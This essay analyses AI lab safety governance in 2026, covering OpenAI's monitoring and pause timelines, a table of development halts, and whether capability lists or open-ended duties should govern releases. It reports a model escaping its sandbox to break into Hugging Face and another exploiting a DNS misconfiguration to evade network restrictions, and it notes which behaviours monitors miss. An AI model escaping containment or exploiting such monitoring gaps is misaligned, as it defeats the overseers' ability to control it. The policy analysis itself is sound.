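OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. Once they give the order, a newer system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November 2026 safety statement. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, almost entirely while the company checks whether the trouble is real.

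#### They depend on foresight too

The July incident also exposed a weakness in these measures. OpenAI had monitoring, but it wasn't running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most risky. Monitoring could have worked without a list of capabilities, but it failed because OpenAI relied on its expectations to decide where to use it.

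OpenAI's new rule reduces this problem. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools once a model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The threshold is based on general capability, so nobody has to predict a particular skill before monitoring starts.

Isolation depends on foresight in another way, because engineers have to think of every way out. On 20 September 2026, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its defences, a model in training used a flaw in the set-up of the system that looks up internet addresses to get past the network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet. The assumption that engineers have found every exit is still easier to defend than the assumption that a list of capabilities is complete, because engineers built the network and can inspect its connections, but can't inspect everything a model has learned.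 However, people make mistakes when they build networks, and models are getting better at finding those mistakes.

Monitoring also needs a description of what to look for. OpenAI's automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. This covers many unforeseen methods, but only those that lead to one of these results. A model that names the author of an anonymous complaint does none of these things, even if someone is killed as a result. Such monitoring is much better at catching a model that acts on computers than at catching one that gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

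Releasing a model gradually can reveal some of these quieter dangers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. CFG gives a harmless example that a safety team probably would not have put on a list of tests. Two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it replied with a definition of the word "distribute".

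### What set off the pauses of 2026

Companies halted or delayed work on AI models several times in 2026. If they relied mainly on lists of capabilities, one would expect them to have made most of these decisions because a model crossed a listed threshold.

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it | Listed threshold or unexpected event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | Its performance in hacking tests | Neither: a familiar danger, but no rule required the decision |
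| July | OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face | Unexpected event |
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls | Tests that couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability | Listed threshold |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in and the Astra results | Both |
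| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model's access to the internet during training | Unexpected event |
| September | OpenAI: rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns that included unauthorised behaviour | Neither: mainly a matter of propensity |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic: pre-training of new advanced models, for six weeks | The company's own decision | Neither, according to Anthropic |

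Only one of the seven decisions followed from a listed threshold alone. The sample is small, and the decisions aren't independent, since the August pause was partly a response to what happened in July. Companies also choose what to disclose. For the last entry, the only evidence about the cause is Anthropic's statement that it decided independently of any safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, relays that statement from TechCrunch.

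The one clear case shows that a written threshold can make a company act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced restrictions the next day. Astra hadn't hurt anyone and wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident. Without a threshold, staff would have had to argue about whether the results were alarming enough to justify pausing.

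The threshold was less useful for deciding what OpenAI should do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one of several critiques of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified its responses to critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with such capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had already reached it. The company announced on 18 August that it would extend the framework, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's critical designation on 1 September. OpenAI was still writing its standards while it applied them, even for a danger it had listed since 2023.

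#### How unexpected was the unexpected?

OpenAI had described much of the July break-in in advance, so it was not simply a failure of imagination. In the entry on hacking in its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model able to act on its own for long periods might bypass the company's sandboxes or monitoring, and that this could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A little over a year later, its models got out of their isolated environment during a hacking test.

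So the general danger was on the list, but the people applying the framework didn't think this model was capable enough to need the full precautions. The September incident also involved getting around network restrictions, which was a foreseeable danger by then. These cases are evidence against relying on people's judgements about *when* a listed danger will arrive, but weaker evidence that dangers come from outside the list. Unlisted dangers may be rare, or people may notice a break-in far more readily than a harm they have no name for.

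California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and that a culture of putting growth ahead of safety was to blame. If he is right, a better list of capabilities would have made little difference, because the problem was the company's reluctance to act on what it knew.

### Fixed lists or open-ended duties?

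Companies have reasonable objections to an open-ended duty to look for unknown dangers. They can't tell when they have done enough, and a regulator can't easily tell a careful search from a careless one if both find nothing. Investigating strange possibilities also takes time away from addressing the risks of biological weapons and hacking, where the danger is well established. And if regulators judge diligence by the number of new risks a company reports, its staff have a reason to produce lurid scenarios. OpenAI's five criteria protect it from having to build a test for every such scenario.

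A fixed list directs money and attention to whatever is on it. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, it said it would handle the problem through usage policies, research and investigations of misuse. Those may be better tools for it, but they don't include a threshold that can stop a release. A company can also comply fully with a list and learn nothing about what else its model can do. This does little harm in a field where the list changes slowly, but the leading AI models change every few months.

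Regulators could avoid some of the vagueness by requiring a set amount of effort and a record of it. For example, they could require a company to spend a stated share of its testing budget on exploration by people with no assigned subject, and to log every danger those people considered and why they dismissed it. An inspector can check the spending and the log without knowing what the search should have found. A company could still explore badly, so someone would have to test the searchers occasionally, perhaps by planting a capability for them to find.

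OpenAI has proposed limits that wouldn't require a list. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before crossing each level, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI said it would rather give up on superintelligence than risk losing human control of the future, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* from РБК-Україна.

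A limit of this kind would apply to a dangerous skill that nobody had thought of, as long as the skill came with greater general ability. That condition may not hold, so any measure of general ability is an uncertain limit on particular skills. OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code, and outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
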